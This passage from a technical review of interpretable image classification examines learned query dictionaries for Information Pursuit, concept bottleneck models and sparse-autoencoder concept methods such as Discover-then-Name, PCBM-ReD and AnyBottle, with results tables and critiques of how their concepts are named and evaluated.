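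Free hyperplanes remove the restriction that had guaranteed readable questions. Several of the same researchers had warned about learned questions before. In the 2022 paper on Information Pursuit, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require readable questions because almost all yes/no functions of an image mean nothing to people. Their example is a decision tree that learned its own questions about birds. Sample photographs from the two sides of its first split show no clear difference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat in the V-IP paper that learned concepts may not be interpretable to the user.

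### Earlier attempts to name hyperplanes

Computer vision researchers had encountered the same problem more than a decade earlier. In *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) wrote that making attributes nameable and making them useful for telling classes apart "appear to be at odds". Their system found hyperplanes that separated easily confused classes, then asked people to name the hyperplanes.

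For each hyperplane, the researchers arranged 45 photographs in order from one side to the other. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers named the property that changed and rated how obvious it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Workers could not answer with the names of objects, scenes or animals. Hyperplanes with an average rating above 3 counted as nameable. One that didn't qualify had elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other.

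For the 50 most obvious hyperplanes, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about six for the 50 least obvious. Parikh and Grauman also found that nameable hyperplanes resemble one another enough for a model to predict, better than chance, which new ones people can name. Their system used these predictions to avoid wasting people's time. It kept only the hyperplanes that someone had named, although keeping the unnamed ones too would have given higher accuracy.

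They also compared the named hyperplanes with hand-written lists. The hyperplanes classified animals more accurately than attributes chosen by cognitive scientists. For outdoor scenes, the hyperplanes did better with colour features, but the hand-written list did better with Gist, a description of a scene's layout designed to capture the properties on that list. Hand-written attributes can therefore be more accurate than learned hyperplanes when the image features already represent those attributes well.

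Other researchers learned short codes without human-provided names. Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth (2012), in *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes*, trained yes/no codes to separate the classes while keeping each answer easy to predict from the image. Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, later tested whether people found such codes meaningful. University staff and students judged whether photographs from the two sides of each learned split showed a consistent visual concept.

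| Method | Splits judged meaningful, objects | Splits judged meaningful, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | 0% | 0% |
| Rastegari and colleagues' codes | 32% | 30% |
| PiCoDes, another method trained on class labels | 71% | 43% |

Training on class labels clearly produced more meaningful splits than chance, but people saw no consistent concept in 29% of the best method's splits for objects, or in 57% for scenes. These methods used image features much weaker than CLIP's, so CLIP hyperplanes could do better. Participants also didn't rate any human-written attributes, which would have shown how high a score is realistic.

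Kolek and colleagues ran no comparable study. Their two examples cover six of the 50 CIFAR-10 queries, and they interpret none of the 1,892 queries for the other two data sets. They acknowledge that they had no automatic way to translate a hyperplane into a concept and had to interpret queries by hand. That effort grows quickly, since naming a Tiny ImageNet query would mean finding what its share of the 200 classes have in common.

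If a query has no name, a user also can't check or correct its answer the way a radiologist can check or correct a concept bottleneck model's answer about a bone spur. Later researchers developed automatic ways to name units discovered in a network, and in their 2025 version, Kolek and colleagues tie every learned query to a written phrase.

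## Learned queries tied to written phrases

In the version of their method that Kolek and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, each learned query has to be one of about 300,000 written phrases, whereas before it could be any hyperplane. Each query therefore has a name throughout training. They compared this dictionary with a list of the same length that GPT wrote for the same task, using the same CLIP model for the answers and the same kind of networks. This is the most direct test so far of a learned dictionary against a prompted one, and the learned dictionary was more accurate on all six data sets.

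### The pool of phrases

Kolek and colleagues call the prompted list K-LLM and the learned dictionary K-Learned, where K is the number of entries. They took the values of K, such as 128 for CIFAR-10 and 824 for CIFAR-100, from the 2024 experiments of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

The pool of permitted phrases, or "query universe", includes the GPT lists for five benchmark tasks. Each list has fewer than 1,000 phrases, so more than 98% of the pool comes from elsewhere. For the rest, the researchers gave LLaMA-3B, a small open language model, captions from the COCO collection of everyday photographs and asked for 20 visual concepts per caption. Their prompt limits each concept to five words and gives examples of good ones, including "hoofed animal", "four-wheeled vehicle" and "flying object". Concepts like these separate the CIFAR-10 classes well, so the pool partly reflects the researchers'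 own judgment.

V-IP can't use the whole pool because training becomes intractable with a very large dictionary, and there are about 10⁴⁸⁵ ways to choose 128 phrases from the pool.

### From a vector to a phrase

Each query has a trainable vector θ in CLIP's embedding space. Before CLIP answers the query, the system replaces θ with the nearest phrase embedding in the pool U:

q = the u in U that minimises ‖θ − u‖²

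In query quantization, a tiny change in θ usually doesn't change which phrase is nearest, so training again needs a straight-through estimator. The system computes the loss with the phrase's embedding, works out how that embedding should change to lower the loss, and applies that change to θ instead.

Suppose, in one dimension, that "driver" lies at 0.35 and "driver on the road" at 0.55. A vector at 0.40 stands for "driver", the closer phrase. If three updates each raise it by 0.02, it reaches 0.46 and the query changes to "driver on the road". K-Learned's classifier therefore trains on the answers to real phrases throughout, whereas Yan and colleagues matched their vectors to phrases only once, after training.

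A few of the published examples show how far a query can travel:

| Starting dictionary | Start | Mid-training | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT list | driver | driver on the road | van on the road |
| GPT list | wide mouth | feeding mouth | freight maul |
| Random phrases | travel distance | horns sound | body with horns |
| Cluster centres | ceiling beam | vintage sedan | station wagon body |

Training replaced "travel distance", which a photograph cannot show, with a visible feature. But it also replaced "wide mouth", which is easy to look for, with "freight maul", which is hard to picture.

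### Alternating updates

Changing a query still undoes what the querier has learned about when to select it, so Kolek and colleagues again train the dictionary separately from the querier and classifier. They make four gradient updates to the two networks with the dictionary frozen, then one to the dictionary with the networks frozen, and repeat. This short cycle replaces the long separate phases used in 2023.

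The networks need inputs of a fixed size, so a history has one place for each query in the dictionary. A separate mask marks the queries the system has asked, so the networks can distinguish a "no" from a query not yet asked.

Training lasts 800 epochs with random histories and 800 with histories that the querier builds. The networks for the GPT list trained for 1,500 epochs with each kind of history, so longer training doesn't explain the learned dictionary's lead.

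### Sparse dictionary learning

The alternation comes from signal processing. Sparse coding rebuilds a signal x, such as a patch of an image, from a few entries of a dictionary D. The entries are called atoms, and the code c lists how much of each atom to use:

minimise ‖x − Dc‖² with at most τ non-zero numbers in c

Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so a common method is the greedy algorithm orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). It picks the atom most closely aligned with the signal, computes the best weights for the atoms chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the signal, and picks the next atom to match what is left. Dictionary learning, for which K-SVD is the classical algorithm, also adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

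| Sparse dictionary learning | Learning a query dictionary |
|---|---|
| Atom | Query |
| A few atoms and their weights | The questions asked and their answers |
| Squared error in rebuilding the signal | KL divergence from the true class probabilities |
| Finding codes for a fixed dictionary | Updates to the querier and classifier |
| Adjusting the atoms | Update to the dictionary |

The link between IP and OMP is more than a resemblance. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, restate a theorem that Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal proved in 2023. Let z be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The quantity to predict is y = ⟨x, z⟩, and the answer to query i is ⟨dᵢ, z⟩. Because everything is Gaussian, the information that the next answer gives about y is

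−½ ln(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation that remains given the earlier answers. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between what is left of x and what is left of dᵢ after removing the directions already used. The most informative query is therefore the one with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign. OMP's rule is the same except that it doesn't divide by the length of what is left of dᵢ. The theorem doesn't cover K-Learned itself, where the target is a class and the answers are yes or no.

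Kolek and colleagues extend the parallel to the dictionary in their Proposition 1. If the querier builds the training histories, the best dictionary for their loss also minimises

Σ from τ = 1 to K of E KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | first τ questions and answers chosen by IP) )

The proof first separates the minimisation over the dictionary from the minimisation over the networks. The sum over τ then follows because training draws every history length equally often. Finally, the proof applies the earlier result that an ideal querier picks IP's queries and an ideal classifier outputs the true probabilities.

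The sum gives every budget the same weight. With 824 queries, budgets of up to 50 make up only 6% of the terms, although the errors are larger there and reducing them can lower the sum more. The proposition therefore describes a dictionary that is good on average over all budgets, which may differ from the best dictionary for a budget of ten queries. It also concerns only the ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that the alternating updates find it. The sum doesn't measure whether the phrases are clear or the answers are true.

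### Results on six data sets

The experiments use four familiar data sets and two new ones, RIVAL-10 (ten classes) and Stanford Cars (car models). The black-box reference is a two-layer network trained on the full CLIP embeddings.

Kolek and colleagues plot accuracy against the query budget. K-Learned was more accurate than the GPT list on every data set and came closer to the black box's accuracy, but did not generally match it. The paper gives exact figures for K-Learned and three variants: one that trains everything jointly, one that allows any vector instead of a phrase, and one that keeps soft answers.

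| Data set | Budget | K-Learned | Joint training | Any vector | Soft answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.73% | 98.26% | 99.62% | 99.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12% | 87.00% | 97.42% | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20% | 75.67% | 79.93% | 82.45% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 83.99% | 83.88% | 84.92% | 87.73% |
| Birds | 100 | 74.52% | 72.14% | 77.54% | 81.65% |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.39% | 79.18% | 82.06% | 87.20% |

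Alternating updates clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and added two to three points on birds and cars. On CIFAR-100, joint training was better by 0.47 points, or 47 of 10,000 test images. That difference is about the size of the sampling error, so the two methods are effectively tied there, as they are on ImageNet-100. The researchers' explanation, that a changing dictionary disrupts the querier, doesn't account for why 824 changing queries should do less harm than 128.

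They also started K-Learned from three different dictionaries: the GPT list, K phrases drawn at random from the pool, and K phrases chosen by K-Medoids, a relative of k-means whose cluster centres are actual phrases. All three led to dictionaries that beat the GPT list, so the search doesn't have to start from a good prompted list. No starting point was best in every case, but the final accuracies differed by up to five points, so the search doesn't reliably find the best dictionary in the pool.

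The random draw served only as a starting point. A random dictionary that stayed fixed during training would have shown how much of the accuracy an arbitrary set of 128 or 824 phrases can provide. The margin over the GPT list is good evidence that fitting the dictionary to labelled images helps, but without that baseline it doesn't measure how good either dictionary is.

Improving the answers can help as much as improving the questions. The V-IP system of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, with Concept-QA answering GPT's phrases, was slightly more accurate than K-Learned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It used about half as many questions and a smaller CLIP model, though early stopping and class-based training labels helped it. K-Learned was more accurate on birds, even when Concept-QA answered every question, but its larger CLIP model may explain that difference.

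For future work, Kolek and colleagues suggest learning the dictionary and using a better answering system at the same time.

### The price of readability

Restricting queries to phrases lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, 3.0 on birds and less than one on ImageNet-100. On cars, phrases did slightly better than free vectors. Hard answers lowered accuracy more on the four data sets with many classes, including by 7.1 points on birds and 7.3 on CIFAR-100.

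A free vector improves accuracy but has no readable name. A soft answer also improves accuracy and keeps the name, though part of the gain may be leakage. The 7.1-point difference on birds is therefore an upper estimate of the useful detail lost when answers are reduced to yes or no.

Liang and colleagues propose a compromise between a fixed phrase and a free vector. They start with the phrase embeddings and let training adjust each one by at most a distance ρ:

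minimise the loss over ΔD, with every column of ΔD no longer than ρ

If a gradient step moves a vector outside its permitted region, the algorithm pulls it back to the region's edge. With ρ = 0, the written dictionary stays unchanged. A larger ρ allows more accuracy, but the vectors keep less of the meaning of their written phrases.

They argue for moving the vectors because CLIP's embedding of a phrase may be slightly wrong. In an idealised model where the correct vectors are perpendicular and an input combines k of them, they prove that errors of size ε in the vectors can increase the squared prediction error by an amount proportional to (k − 1)ε². Their method was more accurate than Label-free CBM and an OMP-based version of IP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365, but not on bird images. It also ran about ten times faster.

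The name of such a query is only approximate, however. In a pool as dense as K-Learned's, a vector that has moved slightly from "red legs" may lie closer to another phrase, but the explanation will still show "red legs". K-Learned, by contrast, changes the name when the vector moves closer to another phrase.

### The comparison with concept bottleneck models

Kolek and colleagues also compare K-Learned, starting from the GPT list, with four CBMs. For this comparison they change the set-up, using CLIP's ResNet-50 and soft answers to match the CBM experiments in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduces Res-CBM, which adds missing concepts to a written list.

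| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| K-Learned, 128 and 823 soft answers | 88.55% | 68.02% |
| Res-CBM | 88.03% | 67.91% |
| LaBo | 87.52% | 67.36% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77% | 67.45% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 82.08% | 56.00% |
| Linear probe | 88.58% | 69.95% |

The linear-probe figures come from Shang and colleagues, who report at most 54.50% for the post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the figure in the later comparison.

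The budgets of 128 and 823 queries cover the whole dictionary, or all but one query if the CIFAR-100 list has its original 824. When the system uses every query, it no longer matters which one it selects next. K-Learned then works like a CBM with a neural network in place of the linear classifier, and its explanation for a CIFAR-100 image consists of 823 decimal numbers.

Its leads over Res-CBM are 0.52 and 0.11 points, or 52 and 11 images out of 10,000. The smaller lead is well within sampling error, and the non-linear classifier could explain either. Res-CBM also used a different number of concepts, 247 for CIFAR-10 and 387 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM was almost as accurate with fewer than half as many concepts.

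The experiments with random words showed that accuracy with this many soft answers is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality. The comparison supports calling K-Learned "competitive" with CBMs, but it isn't evidence that K-Learned's concepts are better.

### Learning as selection

GPT or LLaMA generated every phrase in K-Learned before training began. The optimisation selects from these phrases and can't create new ones. If no phrase describes the marking that distinguishes two similar sparrows, training can't add it to the dictionary. K-SVD doesn't have this restriction, because its atoms can be any vectors.

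The comparison with the GPT list is therefore between K phrases that GPT selected from general knowledge of the task and K phrases that the optimisation selected from a far larger pool using labelled images. When the pool contains the GPT list, the optimisation could have returned that list. The result shows that labels are a better guide than GPT to which phrases a classifier can use, but it doesn't show that training discovers concepts that language models miss.

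The experiments do not compare K-Learned with V-IP using a much longer prompted list. Chan and colleagues had already run V-IP with as many as 45,000 phrases, so a random tenth of the pool, or 30,000 phrases, would have been feasible. If V-IP did equally well with that list, the benefit of K-Learned would be a smaller dictionary and less computation in training rather than better questions.

Kolek and colleagues say that their gains come "at no expense of interpretability" because every query is a known phrase. But a readable phrase doesn't guarantee that the answers match its meaning, because the search favours phrases whose CLIP scores help to separate the classes for any reason. In two of their examples, queries became "zebra stripes shining" and "striped manes". If those examples come from CIFAR-10, which has no zebra class, the true answer to the zebra query is almost always no, and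 the query can be useful only if CLIP's answer is wrongly yes for some classes, such as horses.

Nobody has reported results from repeating the experiment with 300,000 random strings of words, which would test how much the meaning of the phrases contributes. A pool that large covers many directions in embedding space, so a search guided by labels might find useful ones even if the strings are meaningless. Hard answers and small budgets make this more difficult than it was for the linear CBMs with random words.

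### A threshold that depends on the whole dictionary

To turn CLIP's scores into answers, Kolek and colleagues rescale them separately for each image. If sᵢ is the image's cosine similarity to phrase i, and m and M are its lowest and highest similarities to any phrase in the dictionary, then

soft answer = (sᵢ − m) / (M − m), and the hard answer is yes if this exceeds 0.5

A phrase thus gets a yes if its score is above the midpoint between m and M. One consequence, which the researchers don't discuss, is that adding or removing one phrase can change the answers to others. Take a dictionary of three phrases with scores of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.24, and add a fourth that scores 0.30:

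| CLIP score | Answer with three phrases | Answer with four phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.00, no | 0.00, no |
| 0.20 | 0.60, yes | 0.38, no |
| 0.24 | 1.00, yes | 0.63, yes |
| 0.30 | – | 1.00, yes |

The midpoint has risen from 0.19 to 0.22, so the phrase that scores 0.20 is now marked absent instead of present, even though neither the photograph nor the phrase has changed.

Once the dictionary is fixed, the image alone determines the answer to each query. But a yes for "wings" means that the image matches "wings" well relative to its best and worst matches in the dictionary. The best match always gets a yes, even if none of the phrases describes the image. Deleting a silly phrase may also change the answers for the phrases that remain.

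The rule also complicates the main comparison. A phrase that appears in both K-LLM and K-Learned can get different answers for the same photograph, because the midpoint depends on the other phrases in each set. Some of K-Learned's lead could therefore come from better-placed thresholds. Training could even keep a phrase mainly because its very high or low scores shift the midpoint usefully. Giving each phrase its own fixed threshold, like those of the 2023 hyperplanes, would remove this dependence.

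Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tested the same rule in 2024 with a smaller CLIP model. They compared its answers with their own labels for the image–phrase pairs:

| | ImageNet | Places365 | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 50% | 49% | 56% | 66% | 54% |

The larger model in K-Learned may answer better, but Kolek and colleagues don't report checking whether it does. They do name CLIP's unreliable answers as their method's main limitation.

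### The jellyfish

Their worked example is a photograph of a jellyfish from ImageNet-100. Among the first four questions, only "spaghetti-like strands" gets a yes, which fits the tentacles. The chain then continues:

| Question | Answer | Effect, according to Kolek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | No | – |
| Swims | Yes | – |
| Duck quaking | No | – |
| Anemone | Yes | Leaves jellyfish and sea anemone |
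| UFO | Yes | Strongly favours jellyfish |
| Gray and brown fur | No | Rules out sea lion |
| Insect or slug | No | Rules out chambered nautilus |

The prediction is right, and the names make the chain much easier to follow than one made of free hyperplanes. "Spaghetti-like strands" describes the photograph well.

Kolek and colleagues count the yes to "anemone" as a mistake by CLIP, since a jellyfish isn't an anemone, but they accept the yes to "UFO" because the animal's bell looks like one. If the question is whether the concept is present in the image, both answers are wrong. Both probably arise because CLIP measures resemblance, and the only difference is that the resemblance to a UFO helps to identify the right class.

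The classifier can still use them because it was trained on CLIP's answers. If CLIP often answers yes to "anemone" for jellyfish, the classifier has learned that pattern. A person reading the explanation may not know this and might reasonably take "anemone: yes" as the system's conclusion. The chain also does poorly on Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test for a readable history. It is hard to tell which other photographs would get a yes to "UFO", and harder for "duck quaking", which describes a sound. The "no" to "insect or slug" is also correct for a nautilus, so it can rule out the nautilus only if CLIP tends to answer yes for one by mistake.

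### A fixed hierarchy instead of a learned list

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) tries to prevent contradictory explanations by organising the phrases in a given tree of concepts, such as WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The explanation of an image has to follow one path from the top of the tree, such as animal, mammal, cat. It can't include both "jellyfish" and "anemone", because neither is a kind of the other.

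Their dictionary contains the difference between each concept's embedding and that of its parent, which lets the embedding of a cat break down into steps:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The atoms are differences between embeddings, so the explanation of a cat has to include the levels above "cat" in the hierarchy. With ordinary embeddings as atoms, the shortest explanation would be just "cat". A variant of sparse coding searches for the path through the hierarchy that best reconstructs the image's embedding.

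Nguyen and colleagues report better precision (the share of recovered concepts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct concepts recovered) than earlier sparse-coding methods, with competitive accuracy. With few training images, their method also classified more accurately than the other interpretable methods they tested. They use a written hierarchy where one exists and build one automatically otherwise, so their results don't depend on learning a list of queries from class labels.

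The path still ends in the class name, so its last step gives the answer rather than a reason for it. The differences also need interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear" minus "bear" could stand for white fur, but it could equally stand for snow and ice, which appear in many photographs of polar bears.

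## Dictionaries discovered by sparse autoencoders

K-Learned can only choose from phrases that a language model wrote beforehand, and CLIP may not recognise everything those phrases describe. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break embeddings into a large set of reusable parts, without class labels or phrases, and name the parts afterwards. Classifiers that use these parts are about as accurate as a linear probe, but many of the names are vague or wrong.

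### From embeddings to named units

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, took a method that researchers had developed for language models and applied it to CLIP's image embeddings. An encoder matrix W_E turns an embedding a, which has d numbers, into h scores, where h is much larger than d. A ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and a decoder matrix W_D turns the result z back into an embedding:

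z = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a), SAE(a) = W_Dᵀ z

Each of the h units has its own vector p in the decoder. The rebuilt embedding is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation in z. Training minimises

‖SAE(a) − a‖² + λ₁ Σ z

The first term is the error in reconstructing the embedding. The second penalises every activation, so training favours having only a few units active for each image. The hope is that these units match things people recognise. For one photograph of a ball pit, the most active units included "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". Rao and colleagues point out that sparsity doesn't guarantee such a match.

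They used 8,192 units for CLIP's ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. They trained the SAE on the images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web.

To name a unit, they embed the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP and choose the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the unit's vector p. This is a natural choice because p is what the decoder produces when only that unit is active. They use the same named dictionary for every data set and train only a linear classifier on z for each one, with an optional penalty on its weights.

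Class labels played a small part in building the dictionary. Rao and colleagues chose the settings of the ResNet-50 autoencoder by how well CLIP could classify ImageNet pictures from the reconstructed embeddings, which led them to use the weakest of the five sparsity penalties they tried.

### Accuracy of Discover-then-Name

| CLIP encoder | Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
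| ResNet-50 | Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| | LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| | Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| | Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| | LaBo | 78.9% | – | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| | Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| | Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
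| ViT-L/14 | LaBo | 84.0% | – | 97.8% | 86.0% |
| | Discover-then-Name | 83.6% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 86.0% |
| | Linear probe | 83.9% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 87.5% |

Discover-then-Name was more accurate than Label-free CBM in every comparison. It was more accurate than LaBo in five comparisons, less accurate in three and equal in one. This is a good result for a dictionary not adapted to the task, since both other methods use phrases written for the classes.

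However, the training objective almost guarantees it. Let V be the weights of the linear probe. A classifier on the SAE's activations can use the weights V W_Dᵀ, which gives

V W_Dᵀ z = V SAE(a) ≈ V a

If the SAE reconstructs embeddings well, a classifier using its activations can be nearly as accurate as the linear probe, whatever the units mean. A classifier using enough random directions can be too. Rao and colleagues compare their system with other CBMs and a linear probe but not with random directions, so the table provides little evidence about the quality of the concepts.

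A test on Waterbirds-100 is more informative about whether the names are useful. In its training photographs, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, but the test photographs mix them. Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five units per class. For land birds, these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". Using only the names, they deleted the five of the ten units that didn't refer to birds. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall, and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. A person could thus find and remove much of the model's reliance on backgrounds by reading ten names, even though one of them, "clic", has no clear meaning.

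### Vague and wrong names

Every unit is named after the nearest word in the vocabulary, even when no word is close to it. In a small survey, 22 people judged units whose vectors were far from every word to be less coherent than the others. A low cosine similarity between a unit and its name is therefore a useful sign that the unit may be incoherent, but the explanation shows only the name.

The vocabulary also limits how precise a name can be. Two units got the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each unit got the right one. When they removed "bridges" instead, the units' names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous bridge of each type. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would probably not think of a suspension bridge.

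Other names fit the image's general look. One explanation for a junkyard photograph included "toaster", apparently because of corroded metal surfaces. The unit "plane" was active for a picture of an airport terminal. Rao and colleagues attribute this to associations that CLIP has learned.

They also compared the units with human labels from SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, merged units with the same name and set a threshold for each name on separate data. The score for an image is the Jaccard index:

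correct attributes / (correct + missed + wrongly added)

The SAE scored 18.3%. An image would get this score if about 31% of the attributes marked present were correct and the system found about 31% of the true ones. Scoring each attribute directly by CLIP's similarity to its name gave 22.0%. Neither method was reliable for these attributes, and finding and naming SAE units was less reliable than using CLIP directly.

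Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*. They reproduced the core ideas, but not to the extent that the original paper reported. Many of the active units didn't match their assigned names, so the explanations often misdescribed what the classifier was using. They then changed how the method aligns units with words. People in their user study found the new concepts significantly more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly. The original objective has no term for how well a unit fits a word, so it isn't surprising that enforcing a better fit reduced accuracy.

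### PCBM-ReD

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use an SAE only as a source of ideas for phrases. Their system, PCBM-ReD, was published in January 2026 and works in four steps:

1. An SAE breaks up CLIP's embeddings of the training images. For each unit, the system collects the images that activate it most.
2. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small multimodal model from 2024, describes the features in each of these images that help to identify its category. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases.
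3. DeepSeek-V3 scores the candidates, and the system drops those that nobody could see in a picture, that don't help to separate the classes or that describe the background.
4. A greedy search selects the phrases whose CLIP embeddings best rebuild the images' embeddings.

If c₁, …, c_m are the embeddings of the selected phrases, the search tries to minimise

Σ over images of min over β ‖a − Σ β_j c_j‖²

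At each step it adds the phrase that reduces this error most, skipping any phrase whose embedding is an exact mixture of those already chosen. This calculation doesn't use the class labels, though the language models are told what the task is.

To classify an image, the system rebuilds its embedding from a few phrases by sparse coding, for example with orthogonal matching pursuit, and discards whatever is left over. A linear classifier W then works on the rebuilt embedding â = Σ w_j c_j, so its class scores split into one contribution per phrase:

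W â = Σ w_j (W c_j)

Every vector in the final dictionary is the embedding of its own name, replacing the SAE's own vectors, so the mismatch Byrman and colleagues found between a unit's vector and its word can't arise in the same form. But a weight w_j measures how much a phrase helps rebuild an embedding, which may differ from whether the feature is in the picture. Orthogonal matching pursuit can even make the weight negative.

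| Data set | LaBo | PCBM-ReD | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.97% | 84.48% | 83.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.75% | 98.05% | 98.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.04% | 87.27% | 87.48% |
| Food-101 | 92.45% | 93.16% | 93.17% |
| Aircraft models | 61.42% | 62.95% | 64.03% |
| Flowers-102 | 99.35% | 99.39% | 99.45% |
| Birds (CUB) | 81.90% | 84.80% | 84.54% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 90.11% | 90.38% | 90.67% |
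| Textures (DTD) | 77.30% | 81.44% | 81.68% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 81.39% | 81.39% | 83.18% |
| Satellite images (RESISC45) | 91.22% | 93.31% | 94.98% |
| Average | 85.72% | 86.97% | 87.38% |

All the models in the table use CLIP's ViT-L/14. PCBM-ReD was at least as accurate as LaBo on all 11 data sets and came within half a point of the linear probe on average. Its small leads over the probe on ImageNet and birds may come from starting its classifier at CLIP's embeddings of the class names, which helps when there are few examples of each class. The leads can't come from extra information, because the rebuilt embedding contains nothing that the original lacks.

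The older SAE dictionary also had the most trouble with birds. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Gong and colleagues report 68.38% for Discover-then-Name, 72.01% for PCBM-ReD and 72.14% for the probe. Rao and colleagues had found hardly any units for fine details such as bird body parts, which they attributed to the size and content of CC3M. PCBM-ReD instead gets its phrases from the task's own images.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the source of the phrases affects accuracy. They kept the selection procedure but replaced their pool with either phrases that a language model had written without seeing any images or WordNet's "core" list of common words. Their own pool gave higher average accuracy than either replacement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and birds. Phrases from a different image encoder also did worse than phrases from the encoder that the classifier uses. These results are reasonable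 evidence that looking at what an encoder represents produces more useful phrases than general knowledge alone.

Accuracy on the same three data sets had almost stopped rising by 300 phrases, and 50 were enough for reasonable results. The number needed didn't depend on the number of classes. Accuracy with random words levels off at a similar number, so the plateau may be a property of CLIP's embeddings rather than a sign that 300 concepts describe the classes.

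The published explanations give some reason for caution, although they all come from correct predictions. One of the three top phrases for a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog without stripes, was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". For skin lesions, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" was a top phrase for both a carcinoma and an ordinary mole. The explanation for a passion flower included a phrase about the corona "of Passiflora genus", which nearly names the answer because Passiflora is the passion flower's genus.

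### AnyBottle

*Discover-then-Name* uses one dictionary of thousands of units for every task. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a similar pool of 8,192 SAE units but keeps only those that a particular task needs.

They first train a "teacher", an ordinary two-layer network that predicts the class from the embeddings. They then add units one at a time to a simple "student" model. In each round, a least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the units chosen so far and leaves an error R. If c_j lists the activations of unit j over all training images, its score is

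s_j = ‖c_jᵀ R‖ / ‖c_j‖

and the unit with the highest score joins the list. This is the rule of orthogonal matching pursuit, but applied to class predictions instead of embeddings. To narrow the search, the system takes the images with the largest errors, finds the patches that influence the teacher but not the student, and considers only units that are active there. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

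The final classifier has to work with any prefix of the list (the first unit, the first two, and so on), so Stammer and colleagues train it with nested dropout. In each training step, they draw a length l at random, set all units after the l-th to zero and train the classifier on the rest. The first unit is available in every step, but the last of 34 units in only one step out of 34. At test time, the system reads units in order until one class is probable enough. The classifier passed 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla after two units, but needed 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

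This resembles V-IP's early stopping, except that AnyBottle reads the same units in the same order for every image, and only the stopping point varies.

The first 27 units or fewer gave 90% of the full list's accuracy on Imagenette, on ten dog breeds, and on a mixture of 20 animals and machines. Classifying skin lesions took 135 units to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The next table gives the size of the full list and, in brackets, the difference from the teacher's accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The accuracies count every class equally, however many images it has.

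| Data set | AnyBottle | With hard answers | With units picked at random | SAE not adjusted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 34 (+0.3) | 90 (+0.1) | 185 (+0.2) | 81 (−0.1) |
| Dogs, 10 | 37 (−1.8) | 89 (+0.3) | 129 (−1.4) | 36 (−1.4) |
| Machines, 15 | 110 (+0.3) | 141 (−0.9) | 265 (+0.4) | 182 (+0.4) |
| Animals and machines, 20 | 76 (−0.3) | 79 (−1.2) | 150 (−0.9) | 58 (−0.5) |
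| Flowers, 102 | 166 (+1.1) | 335 (+0.7) | 231 (+1.0) | 404 (−1.9) |
| Skin lesions, 7 | 447 (−2.2) | 465 (−4.6) | 428 (−11.7) | 358 (−12.4) |

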